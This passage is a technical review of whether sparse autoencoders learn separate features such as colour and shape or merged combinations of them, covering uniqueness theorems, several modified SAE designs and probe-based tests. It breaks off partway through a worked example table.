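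Low co-occurrence would not show whether a dictionary lists individual properties or pairs of them, as the coloured shapes illustrate. If all fifteen objects are equally common, a colour latent and a shape latent in a dictionary of individual properties have a φ of 0, because colour and shape are independent. Two colour latents have a φ of −0.25 and two shape latents −0.5, because they exclude each other. In a dictionary of colour-shape pairs, any two latents have a φ of −0.07. Neither dictionary has latents that tend to fire together.

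Comparing latents across two dictionaries is more informative. The "red square" latent in one dictionary has a φ of 0.53 with the "red" latent in the other and 0.38 with the "square" latent. *MetaSAEs* also makes this kind of comparison, and reports that latents from ordinary training often match several latents from the new method. Such a match can identify the parts of a combination, but it cannot show which description the network uses, because both dictionaries describe the same activations.

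### Do the parts have separate effects?

Interventions can show how latents affect the rest of the network. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) selected the 16 most active latents on each prompt, removed random subsets of them, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They tried to predict the changes by adding the effects of individual latents.

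For subject-verb agreement in the language model Mistral-7B, this left about 2% of the variation unexplained. When Ma and colleagues replaced the latents with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same total, it left about 12%. The latents did better than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task. In all 18, including interactions between pairs also improved predictions of which subsets had the largest effects.

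This suggests that latents are better units than arbitrary mixtures, but a merged latent could also pass the test. If "red square" and "Tuesday" affect the output independently, their effects will add up whether or not the network represents red and square separately. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to remove only the red part and check whether the network still responds to the shape. The experiment with "short" came close to this by removing the S component from a latent.

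Changing a latent that tracks a single concept can still affect other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that each latent corresponded to at most one concept, and each concept was spread over many latents, but changing one latent's activation generally affected many concepts. Removing the "Germany" part of the Einstein latent might likewise change much more than Germany, even if that part has a sensible label.

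## When the data allow only one dictionary

A factored code for coloured shapes has two exact dictionaries, one with eight latents and one with fifteen, but this ambiguity depends on the data. If features occur in enough combinations and at enough different strengths, only one sparse dictionary can rebuild every activation vector. Peng and colleagues base a theory of language-model representations on this fact. They argue that SAEs merge features when they have too few latents, or too few active ones, and that larger SAEs will separate the features.

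### Size, description length and richness

A dictionary has size *m* and description length *k*, which here means the largest number of latents it needs for any one input. Peng and colleagues assume that activations come from a true dictionary of *M* features, which they call atoms, with at most *K* active at a time.

The true dictionary and its competitors must also have no combination of up to 2*k* directions that comes close to cancelling out. Within each dictionary, two different sets of activations, each with at most *k* active latents, then always give different vectors.

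The data are rich if every possible set of *K* features occurs and the strengths within each set vary enough. When *K* = 2, for example, the directions for red and square span a plane. Inputs that contain red and square in the same proportion lie on one line in that plane, and inputs with ten different proportions lie on ten lines. The strengths vary enough only if the inputs lie on infinitely many lines.

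Peng and colleagues prove that, with rich data, any exact dictionary satisfies

$$k \ge K, \qquad \text{and} \qquad k \ge 2K \ \text{ if } m < M.$$

So no exact dictionary has a shorter description length than the true one, and any smaller dictionary has a description at least twice as long. If *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*, the dictionary is the true one with its latents reordered.

The first inequality holds because a dictionary that uses one latent at a time covers one line per latent, and finitely many lines can't fill a plane. The unlimited dictionary that Till's commenter described avoids this limit only because it has infinitely many latents.

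A similar argument shows that the dictionary is unique. Some pair of latents must span the plane for red and square, and another pair must span the plane for red and circle. When the sizes match, the two pairs must share a latent. That latent lies in both planes, which meet only along the red direction, so it must point along red.

The proof for smaller dictionaries links each true feature to the latents that rebuild it. If *k* is below 2*K*, any *K* features together link to fewer than 2*K* latents, while any group of up to 2*K* features links to at least as many latents as it has members. Peng and colleagues prove that each feature can then be paired with a different latent linked to it, so the dictionary cannot have fewer than *M* latents.

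The cost of a smaller dictionary is usually much more than a doubling. For almost any choice of true directions in *d* dimensions, an exact dictionary with *m* latents (still more than *d*) needs

$$k \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}.$$

In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer latents than the true one would need more than 300 of them active at once.

Their informal example is a vocabulary for describing the view from a window, where a tree stands beside a sidewalk. The single word "sidewalktree" shortens both the vocabulary and the description, but it can't describe a tree alone. Adding "nosidewalk" fixes this, since a lone tree is then a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". But the vocabulary now has two words, the same number as with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a lone tree takes both.

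The example leaves out a vocabulary of three words: "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree". It describes a tree, a sidewalk or both in one word, as Till's merged dictionary does with features. Only the theorem's conditions exclude this vocabulary. If trees and sidewalks each have a fixed size, the data are not rich. If their sizes vary, some scenes need two words, and the vocabulary is then not well-behaved because "sidewalktree" is the sum of the other two. SAE training does not require a dictionary to be well-behaved. An L1 penalty also depends on the average total activation of the latents, whereas the theorem concerns the largest number of latents needed for any input.

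### What coloured shapes lack

Suppose a network assigns perpendicular directions to five colours and three shapes, and represents each coloured shape by adding its colour direction to its shape direction. The true dictionary then has *M* = 8 and *K* = 2. A dictionary with one entry for each colour-shape pair has *m* = 15 and *k* = 1, so the theorem would rule it out if the data were rich.

They are not, for two reasons. First, colours exclude one another, and so do shapes, so ten pairs of colours and three pairs of shapes never occur, out of the 28 pairs that the eight properties form. Second, if each property is either fully present or absent, each of the remaining fifteen pairs gives a single point instead of filling a plane.

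To meet all the theorem's conditions, the data would need inputs that contain red and blue together, or square and circle together, at varying strengths. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives an earlier result for dictionaries of equal size and description length. That result requires *k* + 1 random examples of every possible set, which here means 3 × 28 = 84 examples.

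The dictionary can be unique even if red and blue never occur together. Varied strengths are enough to rule out the fifteen-pair dictionary, because fifteen lines can't fill fifteen planes. They also leave only one exact dictionary with eight latents and at most two active at a time. Each of the fifteen planes must contain two latents, and a latent that doesn't point along a single property lies in only one plane. Leaving out red removes one latent but adds at least three, because each red shape then needs its own mixture, and this brings the total to at least ten. Leaving out square removes one latent and adds at least five.

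Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove uniqueness for a broader class of data in which many combinations are missing. They require that the sets of co-occurring features that contain a given feature have only that feature in common, and that every feature belongs to the same number of sets. Three colours and three shapes meet both conditions. Sixteen examples of each colour-shape pair, each mixing the colour and shape in a different proportion, would determine the six directions if the dictionary has six latents and at most two are active per example. With noisy data, the error in the directions grows in proportion to the noise.

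When features have fixed strengths, seeing them in more combinations may not be enough to determine a single dictionary. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) constructs two very different dictionaries that produce identical data, even though every pair of directions occurs together in both. Each active feature in that construction has a strength of exactly 1 or −1.

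Whether the data allow only one dictionary also depends on the features' directions. In the March 2024 experiment, SAEs learned pairs even when the strengths varied independently. Red and blue had opposite directions there and could cancel, so the true dictionary was not well-behaved and the theorem did not rule out the pairs.

### Recovering the most common features first

An SAE trained on a real model is probably too small to hold every feature, and it never reconstructs perfectly. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle: an SAE with too few latents still finds the features that are most common in its training data. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature *i*, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all features after the *m* most common. The SAE recovers feature *i* if

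$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where *C* does not depend on *m* or *M*. The proof shows that if the SAE rebuilds a set of *K* features well, a single set of latents must span nearly the same space. Comparing sets that share one feature then isolates that feature, as with the red planes.

The principle assumes that each input has exactly *K* active features, that no feature nearly always accompanies another, and that strengths vary over their whole range, but it does not require every combination to occur. Coloured shapes can meet these conditions if their strengths vary, since two-thirds of red objects are not squares.

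The theorem also assumes that the SAE may use exactly *K* latents per input and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Training may not get that close, and most SAE designs didn't in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiments. The guarantee is also weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of features the SAE is guaranteed to recover. SAEs in Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

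Cui et al., in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse. Their guarantee of full recovery applies when almost every input contains at most one feature, so it doesn't cover coloured shapes, which have both a colour and a shape.

Features that imply one another need separate treatment, because "bird" never occurs without "animal". If their strengths are *b* and *a*, the same vector has many descriptions:

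$$a f_{\text{animal}} + b f_{\text{bird}} = (a + \lambda b) f_{\text{animal}} + b\,(f_{\text{bird}} - \lambda f_{\text{animal}})$$

For any positive λ, the direction for "bird" changes, but the two latents fire on the same inputs as before. Peng and colleagues therefore prove that a large enough SAE recovers when each of the two features is active, but not the features' exact directions.

The proof assumes that "bird" can be stronger than "animal". If it never is, λ can be as low as −1, and at that value the "animal" latent is inactive whenever the two strengths are equal. This is absorption, so the guarantee does not cover the case where absorption is easiest.

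### From mixtures to separate features

Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule. In their example, the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and each text mentions either a cat or a dog. Which latents the SAE learns depends on how many are available for these atoms.

| Latents for the family | What they represent | Active on a cat text | A latent for all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|
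| 1 | pet, with some cat and some dog | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | No |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | Yes |

With one latent, the SAE reconstructs a cat text as pet plus half of cat and half of dog. With two, it can reconstruct the text exactly, but no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can have a general pet latent again. On this account, feature splitting is a stage that ends once the SAE has enough latents and is allowed to use enough of them at once.

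The last step needs more than a larger dictionary. If "pet" and "cat" always have the same strengths, two latents can already reconstruct every vector exactly, with only one active at a time, so adding a third doesn't improve anything. Separate latents become useful if the strengths vary independently, or if some texts mention pets without mentioning cats or dogs.

Molecules can also explain latents that mix loosely related meanings. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A dictionary with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these.

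### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of active latents rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128.

The recovery principle implies that latents for common features should persist as dictionaries grow. The researchers matched latents one-to-one between dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, especially in the larger dictionaries.

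Some latents fail to match only because training starts from different random values, so the researchers also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new random seed.

| Gemini latents | Matched after a change of seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

At 32,768 latents, changing only the random seed left nearly as many latents without a match as changing the dictionary size did. Splitting therefore may not explain most of the unmatched latents, but this also means the dictionary was far from unique.

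The similarity threshold of 0.7 makes persistence harder to interpret, because it is just low enough to match a "red" latent with a merged "red square" latent. In simulations with known features and the correct *k*, more than 90% of latents persisted by activation even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The real embeddings fit the theory less well than the simulated data did.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data should share latents for the features common in both. Across five training mixtures, SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%. Some of the mixtures overlapped, which makes agreement easier, but it does so for both methods.

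*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* also predicts that different models share features. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 pairs of latents, one from each model's largest dictionary, whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. These pairs make up about 8% of each dictionary.

The last test looked for general and specific latents in the same dictionary, using letters at the start of words, cities within countries and continents, and species classification. At every level, average recovery was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

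The latent for words starting with "a" followed the predicted U-shape. In Gemini's 512-latent dictionary, it fired on 88–100% of words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". At 2,048 latents, it fired on all the "ah" words but only 24–39% of words in the other three groups, which had their own latents. At 131,072 latents, it fired on 93–100% of each group, and the two-letter prefixes also had separate latents.

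But the U-shape disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at every dictionary size. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about low L0. The return of the "a" latent is therefore weak evidence for an effect of dictionary size, because the larger dictionaries in the original test also had more active latents.

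### Stable latents that may still be combinations

The tests cover only the output vectors of embedding models. They don't show what happens inside a language model, where later layers read the activations and experiments can check which parts those layers use. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

They also use the 131,072-latent Gemini dictionary as a stand-in for the true features. They treat its latents as the atoms that make up smaller dictionaries' latents, the molecules, so each of its own latents is a single atom by construction. Its latents for "a" prefixes were nearly perpendicular, with a median similarity of 0.01, compared with 0.14 in the 32,768-latent dictionary, which independently suggests that it contains fewer mixtures. However, the larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents.

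Some of the dictionary's latents look like combinations. One, labeled "fast-food calorie questions", fires on texts such as "how many calories in a burger king vanilla cone?". It could correspond to a single feature of the model, or it could merge separate features for fast food, calories and questions. The dictionary also has latents for fast food in general and for nutritional information, but their presence does not settle which explanation is right.

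Stability across training runs doesn't show that SAEs have found the true features either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding them, since runs that disagree can't all be right. But a shared bias can also make runs agree. If coloured shapes have fixed strengths, SAEs trained with different seeds and samples could all learn the same fifteen colour-shape pairs.

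Nelson and colleagues' condition on combinations requires, roughly, that any two latents can occur in separate inputs and that no latent occurs only alongside a particular other one. Coloured shapes satisfy it whether the latents are the eight properties or the fifteen colour-shape pairs, so the condition does not single out one dictionary.

Leask and colleagues argue against canonical units partly on the grounds that latents change with dictionary size. Peng and colleagues' results weaken that part of the argument, because many latents do not change. The results leave open whether the latents that persist can be divided. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a latent can have a single meaning and help reconstruct activations well without being a unit that the model uses.

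Even a unique dictionary need not be factored. The theory assumes that atoms exist but not that they are simple properties. If a network gives every colour-shape pair its own perpendicular direction, "red square" is itself an atom, and a perfect SAE should recover it as one.

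## Changing the training objective to recover factors

An ordinary SAE may not need changing if larger dictionaries with enough active latents recover more and more of the true features, as *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* suggests. Other researchers have changed the SAE's loss or design to discourage it from merging factors. Some of these methods let the SAE learn the factors, while others specify in advance how features combine or even which features exist.

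### Penalising similar directions

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till proposes a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder directions. A merged latent raises this penalty because its direction overlaps with those of other latents that share its parts.

Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for five colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent per property has a penalty of 0. In a dictionary of the fifteen colour-shape pairs, any two latents that share a colour or shape have a similarity of 0.5. There are 45 such combinations of latents, so the penalty is 22.5.

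One commenter objected that a merged latent's encoder weights can already be perpendicular to those of the latents for its parts, as in the encoder worked out earlier. Till replied that the penalty would apply to the decoder directions, which do overlap.

Another commenter tried a version of the penalty on a one-layer model, using 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with 17 or 18 latents active in both cases. Till had expected a much larger fall if the model's features were far from perpendicular. But the commenter did not check whether the latents had become simpler, so the trial shows only that the penalty does little harm to reconstruction. In the March 2024 experiment with two colours and two shapes, similar penalties failed to separate the properties.

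Comparing every pair of directions is slow, because 65,536 latents form about two billion pairs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, divide the latents at random into groups of 8,192 at each training step. They penalise each latent only for its closest neighbour in the group:

$$\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \ne i}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent *i*, *m* is the number of latents and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring concentrates the penalty on close neighbours. A similarity of 0.71, as between "red" and "red square", contributes 0.5, while a similarity of 0.1 contributes 0.01. The penalty should be small for slight overlaps because features in superposition have to overlap slightly. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) also squares the similarities, but adds them over all pairs.

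Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with other designs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with 70 latents active on average:

| Design | Variance explained | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.349 | 0.015 |

The composition rate is the share of the variance in the latents' directions that a meta-SAE can explain with about four meta-latents per direction. It is a weak test of this penalty, because a small dictionary can't easily rebuild nearly perpendicular directions, whatever they represent. Random directions would score well too. OrtSAE's good reconstruction rules out random directions, but it doesn't show that the latents are factors. The lower absorption rate is better evidence, because that test compares latents with known properties such as a word's first letter.

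In one example, a BatchTopK latent that fired only on "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. This separates a property from one that it implies, which is different from separating independent properties such as red and square. Korznikov and colleagues did not test against known factors whether OrtSAE separates independent properties.

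The method finds factors only if their directions are nearly perpendicular. If the network has many similar features packed closely together, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture, the penalty would push their latents apart or leave some features without a latent. Till also warned that too strong a penalty could hide true features whose directions are somewhat aligned.

### Penalising latents that a small dictionary can rebuild

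*MetaSAEs* uses a different sign of merging. It trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises each latent whose direction the meta-SAE can rebuild:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is the reconstructed direction and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a poor one. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting as the main dictionary changes.

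The method relies on the meta-SAE being much smaller than the main SAE. In the main experiment, the meta-SAE had 1,800 latents and the main SAE had 20,480. At that ratio, if the main SAE's dictionary contained all 1,500 pairs of 50 colours and 30 shapes, the meta-SAE would have about 132 latents. It could rebuild every pair using 80 of them, one per property. If the dictionary contained the 80 properties instead, the meta-SAE would have only seven latents, too few to rebuild 80 perpendicular directions. The penalty would therefore favour the dictionary of properties.

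On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average strength of correlations between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. An automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. With the penalty about three times as strong, the correlations were 2.6–3.8% stronger than with no penalty, and reconstruction error rose by 13–20%. This contradicts the paper's statement that the effect grows steadily with the penalty's weight.

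None of the examples recovers independent factors from a merged latent, as splitting a "red square" latent into red and square would. An ordinary SAE on Gemma 2 9B had one latent for "cookies", covering both the food and the files that websites store, while the new SAE had a separate latent for each meaning. This separation is useful, but the original latent grouped alternative meanings that do not occur together, whereas a "red square" latent merges properties that do. A latent for "cookies" in web contexts could even be a new conjunction of a word and a topic.

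### Comparing total description lengths

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose between SAEs after training them. They add the bits needed to describe the latents' activations on every input to the bits needed to describe the decoder, which is described once for the whole dataset.

For the coloured shapes, suppose that all fifteen pairs are equally common and every property has a fixed strength. A pair dictionary has to name one of fifteen pairs, and a factored dictionary has to name one of five colours and one of three shapes. Both take the same number of bits:

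$$\log_2 15 = \log_2 5 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.9$$

L0 favours the pair dictionary, which needs one active latent where the factored dictionary needs two, but here that advantage disappears. The two are otherwise equal, so the decoder decides the comparison. The pair dictionary stores fifteen directions and the factored one stores eight. With 768 dimensions and 8 bits per number, each direction takes 6,144 bits, so the factored dictionary saves 43,008 bits.

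That saving occurs only once, so it comes to 0.04 bits per input in a dataset of a million inputs. The saving is larger when factors have many values. With fifty colours and thirty shapes, naming an object takes 10.6 bits with either dictionary, but the factored dictionary stores 1,420 fewer directions, which saves about 8.7 bits per input over the same million inputs.

The tie also requires a coding scheme that uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead describe each latent separately and add up the entropies. A latent that is active with probability *p* costs

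$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input on average, if its strength is fixed. The fifteen pair latents cost 15*H*(1/15) ≈ 5.3 bits, and the eight property latents cost 5*H*(1/5) + 3*H*(1/3) ≈ 6.4 bits. The pair dictionary therefore has the shorter total description once the dataset has more than about 40,000 inputs.

When the strengths of the properties vary, the factored dictionary is better under the more efficient scheme. Rebuilding a coloured shape then takes two numbers with either dictionary. As before, a merged latent must be combined with the latent for whichever property is stronger. Specifying the pair and the stronger property takes 4.9 bits if both properties are equally likely to be stronger, while specifying the colour and shape still takes 3.9. This one-bit advantage does not shrink as the dataset grows.

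Even under the separate-entropy formula, a merged latent can increase description length when the two features do not belong to sets of alternatives. If each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, two latents require 0.938 bits, and adding a latent for the pair raises the total to 0.954 bits, although it lowers L0. If the features instead occur together in 5% of inputs, adding the pair latent lowers the total to 0.859 bits. Minimising description length therefore discourages latents for chance combinations but can still favour them for common ones, whichever code the network uses.

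Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE that gave the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes, which several digits can share. The latents of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits, and those of denser ones looked like small fragments. Strokes are plausible reusable parts, but there is no list of handwriting's true factors to compare them with.

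The method only selects from SAEs that researchers have already trained. If all the candidates merge red with square, the method cannot recover the separate properties. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding entropy to the training loss in future work.

### Nested dictionaries

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs in 2025. As Martin-Linares and Ling describe it, the reconstruction loss adds up the errors from using only the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$, and so on:

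$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots\}} \lVert x - \hat x_m \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary has eight latents. If each represents one property, the dictionary can rebuild all fifteen coloured shapes, but if each represents a colour-shape pair, it can rebuild only eight. A larger dictionary could add a latent for "red square", but if that latent fired in place of "red" and "square", the smallest dictionary could no longer rebuild the object. The nested losses therefore discourage specific latents from replacing general ones.

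This argument depends on the dictionary sizes the researcher chooses. If the smallest dictionary has fifteen latents, it can store all the pairs. If it has fewer than eight, it cannot give each property its own latent, so its latents may mix several properties. Factors too rare for the smallest dictionary also get less protection from merging.

In the comparison above, the Matryoshka SAE had by far the lowest absorption rate, and its composition rate was similar to OrtSAE's. But it explained less of the variance, and Korznikov and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50% more computation than a traditional SAE. Martin-Linares and Ling add that its latents can still be redundant or composite. Matryoshka SAEs recovered fewer than a tenth of the 3,200 independent features in the earlier synthetic tests, so nesting alone does not ensure that an SAE finds the true features.

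Martin-Linares and Ling tried to find a more reliable core of latents. They trained Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and kept the latents that contributed most to the model's next-word predictions. They then froze those latents' encoder directions for the next training run. After seven rounds, only 197 latents had qualified in both of the last two rounds. These latents consistently help the model's predictions, but a useful latent can still represent a combination of properties.

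### Adding products of latents

The methods so far all rebuild activations by adding directions. If a red square's activation differs from the sum of its colour and shape parts, an additive decoder needs another latent for the interaction. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of latents to the decoder:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

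The first sum is an ordinary SAE's decoder, and the others add directions for pairs and triples of active latents. In the earlier example, one unit had an activation of 5 for a red square, 3 for a red circle and 2 for either blue shape. If the latents for red and square are 1 when the property is present and 0 otherwise, $2 + z_{\text{red}} + 2\,z_{\text{red}}z_{\text{square}}$ gives all four values without a latent for "red square".

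PolySAE's 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. Instead, it compresses the latents' activations into a few dozen numbers, squares each one, and maps the results back to activation space. This adds about 3% more parameters on GPT-2 Small, but restricts interactions to a small set of shared patterns.

Koromilas and colleagues tested the method on four language models. They used the single most informative latent to classify texts by properties such as language or profession. The average F1 score rose by about 8 points, with similar reconstruction error. The gain was smallest on Gemma-2-2B, where the TopK score rose from 67.7 to 68.4.

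The central example from Koromilas and colleagues multiplies a latent for "star" by one for "coffee" to represent Starbucks. A language model rated 70,000 of the learned pair interactions and gave 12% of them a score above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning. An interaction's strength was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often its two latents fired together. The researchers interpret this as a sign of real composition, but the decoder assigns a strength to every pair, including those that never occur, so the low correlation could also mean that many strengths are arbitrary.

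They also steered GPT-2's output by adding pairs of latent directions to its activations. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil", for example, led it to mention the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. This test used only the sum of the two single-latent directions, so it is not evidence about the product terms.

PolySAE learns both the parts and their interactions, but assumes that products can describe those interactions. It is best suited to networks whose codes contain interactions. If the network simply adds red and square, the product term should be zero, and the incentive to merge the two latents is the same as in an ordinary SAE.

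Kronecker-factored SAEs (KronSAE) construct their latents as products. An encoder can compute five numbers for colour and three for shape, then multiply each colour number by each shape number to get a latent for every colour-shape pair, as in Smolensky's tensor product. This design assumes that latents form grids. With an ordinary decoder, every pair would still have its own direction, so the dictionary would be conjunctive even if the encoder were factored.

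### Replacing directions with blocks

Some features need more than one direction, such as the circle of weekdays. An SAE tends to cover such a feature with many latents, each for a small part of it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single latents with blocks of several directions:

$$\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Each $D_g$ is a block, $z_g$ is a short list of numbers giving a position in that block, and *S* is the set of active blocks. In two of the three designs, the encoder keeps the *k* blocks with the largest activations, so using several directions in an active block counts the same toward the limit as using one. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits, compared with about 198 bits for 24 active latents out of 3,000.

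The five colours could share one block, with the position inside it giving the colour, and the three shapes could share another. If all eight properties have perpendicular directions, the colours span five dimensions and the shapes span three, so two five-dimensional blocks would be enough for every object. But a two-dimensional block could also hold the plane containing red and square. Fifteen such blocks, one for each pair of colour and shape, would rebuild every object with only one block active instead of two, even if the strengths of colour and shape varied independently. Counting active blocks can therefore favour conjunctions too, in a case where varying strengths would help an ordinary SAE separate colour from shape.

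On synthetic data made by summing lines and curved features, which matched the method's assumptions, the three designs explained 93–97% of the variance in a feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve 3D objects under changing light and searched DINOv3, an image model, for blocks that followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of sunlight and another the amount of shadow, and both fired on all twelve objects. These blocks separate lighting from object identity, as a factored description should, but the researchers found them by searching for that pattern.

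In further synthetic tests, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found that one three-dimensional block sometimes merged three separate linear features, while some curved features were split between two blocks. Splitting occurred even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from firing together raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. They also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions. The right assignment would have lowered the loss, but four training schemes failed to find it.

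Jerpelea and Ananthram report dedicated blocks for colour, shape, position and other properties in real image models, but give no measurements. Block-sparse methods can find which features are present, but they assume that blocks add together and that the researcher has chosen a suitable block size. Fel and colleagues suspect these assumptions would not suit language or video.

### Choosing the concepts in advance

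In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) specified the factors before training. They labelled about 1,500 image prompts with concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes and sitting, then trained a model to reconstruct the prompts' representations in Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. The model represents each concept with its own ten numbers, which are zero when the concept is absent and take the same learned values whenever it is present.

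The labels decide which numbers are active, so the model needs neither an encoder nor a sparsity penalty. Since a concept's ten numbers never vary between prompts, the decoder always turns them into the same vector $v_k$. The reconstruction is therefore the sum of one fixed vector per concept:

$$\hat x = \sum_{k \in S} v_k$$

This is an additive approximation like the one for coloured shapes, and the researcher supplies the labels. The method can merge "blond hair" with "blue eyes" only if someone defines the combination as a concept.

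El Harzli and colleagues replaced brown hair with blond hair in settings where the training data had no character with both blond hair and blue eyes. They checked more than 50 of the edited images by eye, and the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them. Some edits also changed other parts of the image, and they note that hair colour may be an easy case. The result suggests that the prompt representations are close enough to additive for this edit to work, but the labels had already specified which factors the model should use.

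## Tests that tell the two codes apart inside a network

A researcher who already knows the factors can test a network's activations directly, without training a dictionary. However, a linear probe for colour does not tell the two codes apart. The researcher records activations for many coloured shapes and trains a weighted sum and a threshold to separate red objects from the rest, which succeeds under both codes.

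In a factored code, the probe finds the direction for red, while in a conjunctive code like Thorpe's local one, it adds up the directions for the red pairs, as Olah points out. Testing the probe on new pictures can't tell the two codes apart if the pictures show the same fifteen pairs it was trained on, because a probe on a conjunctive code already has a suitable weight for each pair.

Probes can succeed even on groupings that a network was not trained to distinguish. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. Probes on the last hidden layer averaged 96% accuracy across all 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two groups of four.

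### Withholding some of the pairs

The remedy is to test the probe on pairs it was not trained on. Suppose it is trained to separate red squares from blue squares and is then tested on red and blue circles. In a factored code with perpendicular colour and shape directions, red and blue differ by the same vector for circles as for squares, so the probe separates the circles too. In a conjunctive code where each pair has its own perpendicular direction, the circles' vectors are perpendicular to the squares' vectors, so both circles get the same score and accuracy is 50%.

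Bernardi and colleagues call this measure cross-condition generalisation performance. They average it over every choice of withheld conditions and compare the average with values from data in which the conditions have random positions. In the digit network, only the two groupings it had learned to report scored significantly above chance.

The withheld pairs should include both colours. If only the red circle is withheld, the probe trains on one red object and two blue ones, which biases it towards blue. In the perpendicular code, a standard classifier that scores the red square at +1 and the blue objects at −1 gives the red circle −⅓ and so classifies it as blue. If only a blue object is withheld, the classifier labels it red, so accuracy on the withheld object is 0% in either case.

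A score below chance can also be a real effect. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* describes a decoder trained to classify, from brain activity, whether a player was on the left or right of a screen. The decoder scored 0.73 for the position of the prey the player had chosen and 0.32 for the position of the other prey. The paper interprets the lower score as the same axis reversed.

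The parallelism score, also from Bernardi and colleagues, requires no probe. For each shape, a vector runs from the blue object to the red one, and the score is the average cosine between these vectors. It is 1 for a factored code and 0 for a perpendicular conjunctive one. Bernardi and colleagues try every way of matching red conditions with blue ones, instead of assuming that red squares go with blue squares, and keep the highest score. They therefore also need shuffled data to estimate the chance level.

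### A worked example

Suppose two networks have these average activations:

| Object | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
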